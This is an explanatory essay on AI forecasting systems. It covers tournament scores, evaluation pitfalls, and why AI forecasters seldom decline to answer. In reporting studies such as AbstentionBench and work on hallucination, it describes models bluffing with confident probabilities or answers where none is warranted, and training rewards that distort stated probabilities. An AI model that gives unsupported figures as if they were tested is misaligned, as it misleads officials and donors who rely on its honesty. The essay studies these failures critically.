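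Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, whereas if 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5%. Detecting such errors therefore takes hundreds of rare, unrelated events, which ordinary tournaments don't collect. Even then, a forecaster who had judged dam failures and plane crashes well might be bad at forecasting AI. The lack of a reference class is therefore a more serious obstacle than the number of events needed.

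Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who are unsure will lean towards the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens. For example, someone who thinks that 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are equally plausible gets the best expected score by stating the average, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. Anyone weighing the cost of a precaution against the expected damage should also use the average, so this is not really a distortion.

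### Deciding without a number

Policymakers who refuse to use a probability still imply one by what they decide, as ministers did when they acted on the pandemic scenarios. A government that rejects the $500 billion safety rule is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 5%. The superforecasters' median of 2.13% for a catastrophe by 2100 would support that decision, but the AI experts' 12% would not.

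In a related argument, Karger says that people at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big they think it is. Published estimates give them something to disagree with, and show later whether opinion has shifted. He compares these estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison makes the extinction estimates look better tested than they are, because inflation forecasters find out every year how wrong they were. But his point about disagreement holds up. Without numbers, the researchers could hardly have discovered that the concerned and the sceptical were so close on the next thousand years and so far apart on this century.

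Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge at the start of their essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. Nobody will ever have a reference class of human extinctions, so a rule that governments may act only on risks with a reference class would stop them from acting on extinction risk from AI, however strong the other evidence became.

These are good reasons to state an assumption, but they don't make 3% or 0.38% any more reliable. Some decisions may not depend on the exact figure. In the tournament, both superforecasters and experts said they would give AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing the various risks, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed eightfold. Relying on an unsupported number can do the most harm in decisions such as whether to ban the development of more powerful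 AI. A ban would be so costly that someone who believed the risk was 3% might support it, while someone who believed it was 0.01% would not.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, because the outcomes become known and forecasters can build up a track record. So far, many of these forecasts have been too low.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Participants also underestimated scores on three tests of language models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

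Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored another 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Some of the main misses are below, along with one that the blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
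| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 | 5% (top human and AI forecasters, summer 2026) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |

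The Millennium Prize problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million reward. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. Todd had put the chance of it happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. In September 2026, within months of the 5% forecast, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

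Even if the solution is correct, one surprise can't refute a 5% forecast. A run of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how closely the questions are related. If the tournament's four AI questions had been unrelated, we could multiply their probabilities, and the results would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the results are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

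Misses in separate years are more informative, because forecasters have a chance to correct themselves in between. A forecaster whose medians are well placed should be too low about half the time, so the chance of being too low five years in a row would be 1 in 32. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If so, they have been learning too little from their errors.

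Todd says that in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected for this at the end of 2025. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that the best model in January could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert five hours. She expected that task length to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March it was already about 12 hours, though with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and she thought her forecast much too conservative.

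Todd's list of misses is evidence only about the forecasters he covers, since other collections of forecasts show different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts made about a year ahead and found that most of the median forecasts were close. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at a 2016 survey in which 352 researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged that the researchers had been about right overall. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks bold public predictions. Four of the five it had settled by September 2026 were too optimistic, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

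The choice of measure also matters. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes extremely rapid progress. In November 2026, some of the people behind it calculated that AI's speedup of AI research was about five months ahead of the scenario (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). The same month, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research work, and found that the tasks AI could complete 80% of the time were more than 100 times shorter than the scenario implied. Both comparisons could be right, since AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks.

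Forecasters have also done better on some subjects than others. Most expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the best-known AI forecasters have done well on technical progress and much worse on politics and culture. This is a reason to trust extinction estimates less, because they depend on how governments and the public respond as well as on what AI can do.

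The superforecasters' own answers give a better idea of how much the speed of AI progress matters than how far they underestimated the maths scores, so it would be wrong to correct their 0.38% by multiplying it by that factor. After the tournament, Hadshar reports, 78 of them gave a median of 0.225% for extinction by 2100, which rose to 1% on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. The AI experts who answered the same question went from 2% to 6%. Even if superforecasters became certain that such AI was coming, their estimate would still be well below the experts', so their errors about AI progress explain only part of the gap.

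In December 2024, a sceptic had good reasons to doubt any date for AI solving a great mathematical problem. But expecting mathematics to carry on much as before was also a forecast, and a worse one than most. When people know little about how fast a technology will change, they should allow for both fast and slow change. Expecting no change needs as much evidence as any other forecast. A rule that nothing would change did at least as well as individual participants across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, but it would have failed badly on the AI tests. It did well overall partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow trends.

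Narayanan and Kapoor face the same difficulty when they turn to policy. They argue that governments should not restrict AI development and should choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check that their policies would be good if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle about who has to make the case, but it doesn't help estimate how large the risk is.

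## What AI forecasters are scored on, and whether they abstain

An AI forecaster is a language model that outputs probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a fixed research procedure. During 2026 the best ones came to roughly match the best human forecasters on standard questions. They will also answer almost any other question within minutes, and their answers look the same whether or not anyone has tested them on that kind of question.

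### From a question to a probability

In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked bots whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before 15 March. A typical AI forecaster handles such a question like this:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as what the company has announced and how long filings usually take, and writes search queries for each.
2. It retrieves news and documents and discards what is old or irrelevant.
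3. A language model reasons from this material to a probability. The instructions for Metaculus's own bots tell the model to consider what happens if nothing changes, and to describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to.
4. The system repeats the process, because the same model can give different answers on different runs.
5. It averages the answers, or another model reads the reasoning and settles on a figure.
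6. It may adjust that figure to correct a known bias.

Some developers skip most of this. xAI gave its model the question and ordinary search tools, then averaged eight forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. That was enough to place it among the top two outside teams at the time. Others add steps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), having a system answer smaller questions first improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a supervising model that looks into disagreements between runs made the system more accurate.

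*AIA Forecaster* also uses an adjustment called Platt scaling. In its simplest form, this turns a probability *p* into

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where the developers choose *a* from past results. If *a* is 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78% and one of 30% becomes 22%. This helps when a system's forecasts have been too close to 50%. A forecast of exactly 50% stays where it is.

Researchers can also train a model on forecasting itself. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search old news about 1,028 events and forecast each outcome as of several earlier dates, then rewarded it based on its Brier scores. On 230 later events, its average score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. (For questions with several possible answers, this version of the score runs from 0 to 2.) Before training, the model did only slightly better than spreading the probability evenly over the answers,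 which would have scored 0.771.

The main advantage of AI forecasters is how much they can read. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. He also reports that these systems can't open some web pages and sometimes misapply probability. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that giving models recent news made them more accurate on some subjects but less accurate on others, partly because they gave rumours too much weight.

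### Scores in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasters. Its dataset questions come from templates applied to sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The scores below are from Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, and equal 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the Brier score.

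| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, with certainty | 100 | 0 |
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI forecasters | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Over 61 | About 0.15 |
| 50% for everything | 50 | 0.25 |

Harford notes that all of these forecasters are closer to guessing than to perfection. But nobody could score 100 on questions involving real chance, and a forecaster who knows only the base rate can score well on easy ones. If 11% of the events in a test happened and nothing distinguished them from the rest in advance, a forecaster who said 11% every time would score about 69.

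Difficulty is also the main problem with comparing the top two figures, because the superforecasters answered in 2024 and the latest AI systems have answered none of the same questions. ForecastBench adjusts for differences in difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable every year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

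In July 2026 a system from Cassi AI became one of the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often need more judgement than dataset questions. Critics suspect that such systems rely on market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but others have raised the same point. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested every forecaster with enough resolved market questions. By August, 442 of them had done worse than the market price they were shown, and none had beaten it by more than luck could explain. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so.

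Metaculus's tournaments provide a cleaner comparison, because professionals and bots answer the same questions at the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into one team and ten professionals into another. The latest results are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

| Tournament | Bots' average score per question against professionals |
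|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Zero would mean the teams did equally well. The summer gap of 0.26 points is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be somewhat behind or somewhat ahead. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Choosing good bots also matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

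### How a test can flatter a forecaster

Live tournaments take months, so developers often test a system on events that have already happened and tell it to ignore anything after a certain date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that information from after that date leaks into these tests in several ways.

A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer, because the test includes only questions that have already been settled. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, and a developer used the question in a test in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knew the test's date could deduce that the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found similar giveaways in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another.

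Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which most of the world had not heard of until the pandemic. Models may also know about events after their stated training cutoff.

Testing on future events fixes these leaks, but Paleka and colleagues point out that a system can still win by gambling when many answers depend on one event. Imagine 100 questions about whether new laws will pass, each with a 90% chance if one candidate wins an election and a 10% chance if the other does, where both candidates are equally likely to win. A well-calibrated forecaster says 50% every time and scores 0.25. A gambler who says 90% every time expects to score 0.09 if the right candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but he has an even chance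 of beating every calibrated rival. If several gamblers enter a tournament, one of them will probably win it. Bosse and colleagues call forecasting an "ungameable" measure of intelligence, which is true only if the questions are varied enough that no single event decides most of the answers.

These pitfalls are a reason to discount many of the claims from 2024 and 2025, which relied on tests of past events. They matter less for Metaculus's 2026 results, because the events had not yet happened and the questions covered subjects from space launches to sport. Those results are limited more by which questions a tournament can use.

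### The questions behind the scores

A question is useful for a tournament only if the organisers can settle it soon. Metaculus's 297 scored questions from the spring resolved between January and May 2026. Besides OpenAI's filing, they covered the number of cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On ForecastBench, a new system gets a preliminary score after about ten days and a place on the main leaderboard after 50 days.

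The selection of questions can be strict. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch used language models to draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company analyses. Other models then kept only questions that they rated "great" for quality and clarity and judged that another AI system would "very certainly" be able to settle. Removing duplicates left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of those drafted. The instructions also required every question to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, within about three months of its creation.

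AI forecasters have skill on these questions. About 29% of the events happened, so always forecasting 29% would have given a Brier score of about 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, an improvement of about 35%. That is good evidence for trusting it on next month's court rulings and interest rates. The questions also covered a much broader range of subjects than any single human expert does.

It helps little with longer horizons. Some of the questions were based on revenue forecasts for 2030 and 2035 that Stockfisher, a stock-picking tool, had produced for every company in the S&P 500. The researchers turned this material into questions that would resolve by the end of December, because nobody can score a forecast for 2035 yet. Preseen's public questions likewise include whether the Nasdaq share index will fall at least 65% from its peak before the end of 2030.

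No AI forecaster has a ten-year record, since the best current systems date from 2026. Tests on past events can't easily fill the gap, because recent training text contains the outcomes. A fair test of 25-year forecasts like those in Tetlock's nuclear weapons study would need a model trained only on text from before about 1997. Including long-range questions in an ordinary test can also bias the results. Paleka and colleagues found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a dataset of questions that had all resolved by January 2024. It could resolve that early only if the answer was yes. A test that collects long-range questions this way will include dramatic events that happened quickly and omit all those that never happened.

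Another gap is conditional questions, which concern how likely one event is if another happens, for example whether a stock market crash would be more likely if the Democrats won an election. Officials often need this kind of answer, as British ministers did when they asked what new restrictions would achieve. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts, although *AIA Forecaster* left them for later work. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to a year later thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. A new test was in preparation.

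As with the pandemic scenarios, nobody can check a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true. Even then, the forecast may not show whether the condition caused the outcome. A recession might be more likely after a Democratic victory only because a weak economy had helped the Democrats to win. An AI forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by estimating the chances of many combinations of events. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but feasible for a machine. Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works. The institute is testing it on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

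### Why AI forecasters always give a number

Institutions that ask for forecasts of unforecastable events mostly ask long-range or conditional questions, which a good forecaster would sometimes have to decline to answer. AI forecasters have little opportunity to decline and are not rewarded for doing so.

The instructions given to AI forecasters often rule out abstaining. Those for Metaculus's own bots begin by telling the model that it is "a professional forecaster interviewing for a job" and end by requiring a probability from 0 to 100 on the last line. The model would therefore have to give a number even if it concluded that nobody could know the answer.

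Tournament rules also favour answering. Metaculus ranks bots by their total score rather than their average. In the spring, one bot came 41st because it had answered only 51 questions, though its average would have put it in the top five. The rule has a good reason, since a bot can easily get a high average on a few questions by luck. The effect also appears in Metaculus's public contests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's bots came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. It also came 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who finished ahead of it was in that group.

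Under this rule, skipping a question counts the same as an average result, because each score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question. If nobody can predict the answer and every other forecaster says 50%, a bot that skips the question neither loses nor gains. The leaderboard doesn't show whether a bot skipped a question for good reasons or because it crashed.

Training discourages abstention more strongly. Ye and colleagues reward their model based on its Brier score on resolved events and penalize answers in the wrong format. A reply that gives no probability fails the format check, even if it explains well why none is warranted. The model also never trains on unresolved questions, because there would be no outcome to score its forecasts against.

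A proper scoring rule at least discourages bluffing, but even this depends on the details of training. Developers commonly divide each reward by how much rewards vary among a group of answers to the same question. Ye and colleagues prove that this can shift the probability a model is trained to report away from the true one. For example, if the true probability is 70% and scores vary twice as much when the event does not happen as when it does, the division halves the weight on "no" relative to "yes", and the model is trained to report 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82%. When Ye and colleagues left out the division, their model's probabilities improved.

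A single probability doesn't show how much the forecaster knows, as Ellsberg's urns illustrate, and even perfect training on such scores wouldn't fix this. A system may honestly answer 50% both for a fair coin and for an obscure company's lawsuit about which it has found nothing. Both answers get the same score, so training doesn't reward the model for marking the difference. A minister who reads "50%" can't tell whether it reflects well-understood odds or ignorance, and a forecast of 5% could likewise be based on thousands of past cases or on none.

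AI forecasters often produce information that would help to separate the two, and then discard it. Imagine that eight runs give these probabilities:

| Question | Eight runs (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | 48, 49, 50, 50, 50, 50, 51, 52 | 50% |
| Lawsuit | 5, 10, 20, 45, 55, 80, 90, 95 | 50% |

The user sees only the average of the eight runs. Wide disagreement among them is a useful warning, but close agreement is weaker evidence of knowledge, because all eight come from the same model and may share a mistake. Another clue, as with the urns, is how much a forecast changes when new evidence arrives. Ye and colleagues' model forecasts the same event on several dates, but its reward is calculated separately for each date, so it gets no reward for warning on the first date that its forecast could soon change.

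### Whether general-purpose models decline

Many people who want a forecast will ask an ordinary chatbot, which is free to say that it doesn't know. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how often language models use that freedom. They gave 20 models more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, which covered six situations in which a model should hold back:

- nobody knows the answer
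- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the question leaves out a necessary fact
- the user's meaning is unclear

In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model passes if it asks for the weight, says it can't answer or otherwise makes the uncertainty clear. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

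Models usually abstained when nobody knows the answer, and their results on one set of such questions were nearly perfect. They struggled in every other situation. On a set of medical questions with missing details, some models almost never abstained. Larger models were hardly better than small ones.

Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining, on average. Sometimes a model's reasoning included doubts, but its final answer was still definite. Letting models reason at greater length made their answers more accurate but generally reduced abstention further. A carefully written instruction improved abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

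The finding about reasoning comes from only a few models, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The result on unknowable questions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would decline to make an unwarranted forecast. A model can correctly classify the question of whether two countries will be at war in 2040 as unknowable and still answer "about 15%". With a caveat, that answer might even count as abstaining under AbstentionBench's broad definition. Testing for unwarranted forecasts would require asking for probabilities and checking whether the model had any basis for them.

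*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, offers an explanation for the guessing. Most of the popular tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing therefore earns it 0.1 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who choose models by their scores on such tests will end up with models that guess, much as clients who can't recognise a good "I don't know" end up with experts who bluff.

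They propose telling the model in advance how confident it needs to be, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose confidence is *c* then expects to score

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

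| Confidence in the answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |

OpenAI, where Kalai works, published an example alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. A newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores higher if only right answers count. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it averages −2.01 per question and the newer one −0.56. Both are reasoning models, so a model can be trained to reason and still decline to answer.

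The penalty suits questions whose answer the model either knows or doesn't, but is less suited to forecasts. With a threshold of 75%, a model should refuse to say whether a coin will land heads, although it knows the odds exactly, or who will win a lawsuit it knows nothing about. It should answer "no" when asked whether an unprecedented disaster will happen next year, even if it has no idea whether the chance is 1% or one in a million.

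## Whether AI forecasts increase the pressure or relieve it

In July 2026, after some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would be cut in half by 2040. Nobody can settle that question until then. As he recounts in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

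The agreement suggests that the machines did in minutes roughly what a skilled person would have done. It is much weaker evidence that 7% is right. AI forecasters usually run on one of a few leading language models, search the same web and follow similar procedures. They may also copy people. Paleka and colleagues cite a question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their bets since May 2023, so a model could repeat the market's price.

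The value of a second or third opinion depends on how closely the forecasters' errors are related. If *n* forecasters are equally good, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average, as a share of one forecaster's, is

√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Three forecasters with unrelated errors would cut the typical error to 58% of one forecaster's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, they would cut it only to 93%, so the second and third opinions would add little. Nobody knows the correlation for questions like the one about colds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has focused on accuracy and paid little attention to whether different models make the same errors.

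FutureSearch's system also gave reasons for its answer. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and 50 years of vaccine work had failed. The project's own timetable left little room for trials and mass use before 2040. People might not bother with regular nasal sprays to avoid a mild illness. Finally, the United States does not routinely count colds, and the pandemic made recent years a poor baseline.

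This last point means the question might never resolve, and it makes the 7% ambiguous. If colds have a 10% chance of halving, and there is a 70% chance that anyone could prove it if they did, then 7% is the chance of a proven halving. A donor who wants to know whether colds will halve should use 10%.

Fifty years of failed vaccines are a good reason to think a halving is unlikely. But justifying a figure as exact as 7% takes a track record at a similar horizon, and no AI forecaster has one. A donor who would support the project at any chance above 1% would make the same decision at 7% or 8.8%, but not at 0.5%. Three answers based on much the same material can't do much to establish whether the true chance is nearer 7% or 0.5%.

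### The treaty

Alexander also asked how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These low forecasts were unwelcome because his movement was putting its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the question was probably not one AI forecasters are good at, and added that AI experts had predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had.

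Alexander was right to discount the figures, since nobody has shown that AI forecasters can predict treaties of this kind. But the same objection applies to the question about colds in 2040, where he was pleased to see the answers agree. He admits that it was "a bad look" to reject AI forecasters the first time they really challenged his worldview. His point about experts is weaker, because their better record is on how fast AI improves. A treaty depends on politics, where the best-known AI forecasters have done much worse.

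The figures also matter less to his movement than they seem to, because a campaign's value depends on how much it changes the chance of a treaty. If spending $100 million raised the chance from 1% to 2%, and a treaty were worth $50 billion, the campaign would be worth $500 million on average, five times its cost. If the chance were 30% with or without the campaign, the money would be wasted. To tell these cases apart, campaigners need two conditional forecasts, one with the campaign and one without, which are harder for AI forecasters to make than ordinary forecasts.

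### The case that AI makes the pressure worse

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. AI makes numbers so cheap that institutions stop accepting "no forecast exists" as an excuse.
2. People think a machine's number is objective.
3. They assume that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones.
4. Companies that sell forecasts gain more by answering than by declining.

AI has made forecasts cheaper. Alexander estimates that a forecast from a team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes weeks. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes a typical official as having 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. An AI forecaster can easily meet that deadline, which is too short for a human team.

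Officials may therefore refuse to accept that nobody knows, but this is conjecture. Institutions that wanted an unsupported guess could already usually find an expert to supply one. AI can now produce a guess that looks like research because it has 212 sources attached.

AI could also discredit forecasts by making conflicting ones easy to produce. Suppose a system's answers to a question vary from run to run, with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 points. An official who wants a high figure can ask ten times and quote the highest answer, which will be about 14.6% on average. An opponent can do the same and quote the lowest, which will be about 5.4% on average. After enough of these disputes, people may stop believing any of the forecasts, including the good ones.

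The second premise has some support. Alexander expects people who would dismiss a pundit's 11% as falsely precise to "eat it up" when it comes from an AI, because science fiction has taught them to imagine machines thinking that way. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore tested a similar idea before chatbots arrived, in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Members of the public gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person, including when they forecast songs' popularity. But professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

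*Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports a similar account from Laura Gilbert, who worked on data science at 10 Downing Street and described policy experts dismissing her data models. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that officials with their own views won't necessarily defer to a machine.

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. This reaction would limit the influence of a bad weather app, but not that of a bad forecast for 2040, because nobody will see the mistake for 14 years.

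Machines are not free of human biases either. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested language models on artificial series of numbers in which part of each value carries over to the next:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *ρx*ₜ + noise

Here *x* is the distance from the long-run average and *ρ* is the share that carries over. If *ρ* is 0.2 and the current value is 10 points above average, the expected next value is 2 points above. Someone who thinks *ρ* is 0.5 will predict 5 points above. The smaller models made this kind of error, as people had in an earlier study, and the error was worse when the true *ρ* was low. The best AI forecasters use larger models, so they may not share the bias.

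Descriptions of AI's forecasting skill in general terms are easy to find, as the third premise predicts. Dan Gardner writes in *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* that AI is turning into one of the world's top predictors of human affairs. He co-wrote *Superforecasting* with Tetlock, so he knows how forecasting tests work, but a reader could take his claim to include human affairs in 2040. Branding may encourage the same mistake. Alexander thinks an AI forecaster could become as widely trusted as the election forecaster Nate Silver, and people who trust a product's name may not ask which of its answers anyone has tested. Alexander himself makes this distinction, noting that there is less evidence about long-term, society-wide and very strange events. There is no good evidence on whether officials make the same distinction.

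The fourth premise fits what sellers have done so far. After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his July article, the company added a feature for forecasting the effects of a single event, which Alexander still considered an unproven kind of forecast in November. But its system also produced an unprompted warning that the fall in colds might be impossible to measure, so a seller can provide a forecast and still give the customer reasons to doubt it.

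The incentive is stronger when customers can't check the results. Rhombus Power, a California company, told military officials that its AI platform had predicted North Korean missile launches and Iranian attacks, often weeks ahead. Its chief executive said the platform had forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine "months in advance almost to the day", and told Ukraine's defence minister that it had been accurate to within 12 hours. The company won an American military contract worth up to $200 million.

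The American watchdog group POGO found in *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026) that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. POGO cited emails, military assessments, former employees and officials. A former vice president has also sued the company, alleging among other things that it mishandled classified information to make its products look more capable. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence for his allegations.

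Even if the invasion forecast was as good as the company says, a buyer would need to know how many other attacks the platform had predicted. A company whose system warns of 30 invasions and gets one right can truthfully advertise the correct forecast. A buyer can learn the system's full record only by seeing every forecast with its date, including the false alarms.

### The case that AI relieves the pressure

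The optimistic argument also has four premises:

1. A model has no career to protect, so it has no reason to bluff.
2. Users can ask it the same question in many wordings and see whether the answer changes.
3. Researchers can test it on thousands of questions and map where its skill ends.
4. It gives ranges and reasons to anyone who asks.

A model can't lose its job, but its training and its developer's business can reward guessing just as a career does. Careers can also discourage people from giving exact numbers. Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that eminent experts have little incentive to give explicit probabilities, because "the best they can do is tie" and a wrong number can lower their status. According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), he complained that experts use vague phrases such as "a distinct possibility" instead. An AI forecaster gives a number. On questions where it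 has skill, this is an improvement because others can score the forecast. On questions where nobody has skill, a vague phrase may reflect what people know more accurately than a number would.

The second premise is correct but limited. A person asked the same question twice remembers her first answer, but a model can start afresh each time. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) gave models the same forecasting questions with different instructions, such as warnings against overconfidence or a preference for round numbers. An institution could run a similar test to see whether a forecast of 7% changes when the prompt is reworded.

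It could also ask related questions whose answers must be consistent. For example, the chance that colds halve by 2035 can't be higher than the chance that they halve by 2040. If a system gives 9% for 2035 and 7% for 2040, at least one answer is wrong, and the error is visible immediately. Twenty such questions at $8 each would cost $160.

Passing these checks proves much less than failing them. The nuclear weapons experts' ten-year and hundred-year forecasts were consistent, but nobody knows whether they were right. The checks also help only if users want to find problems, because an official can use the same 20 answers to show that a forecast is unstable or to pick a convenient answer.

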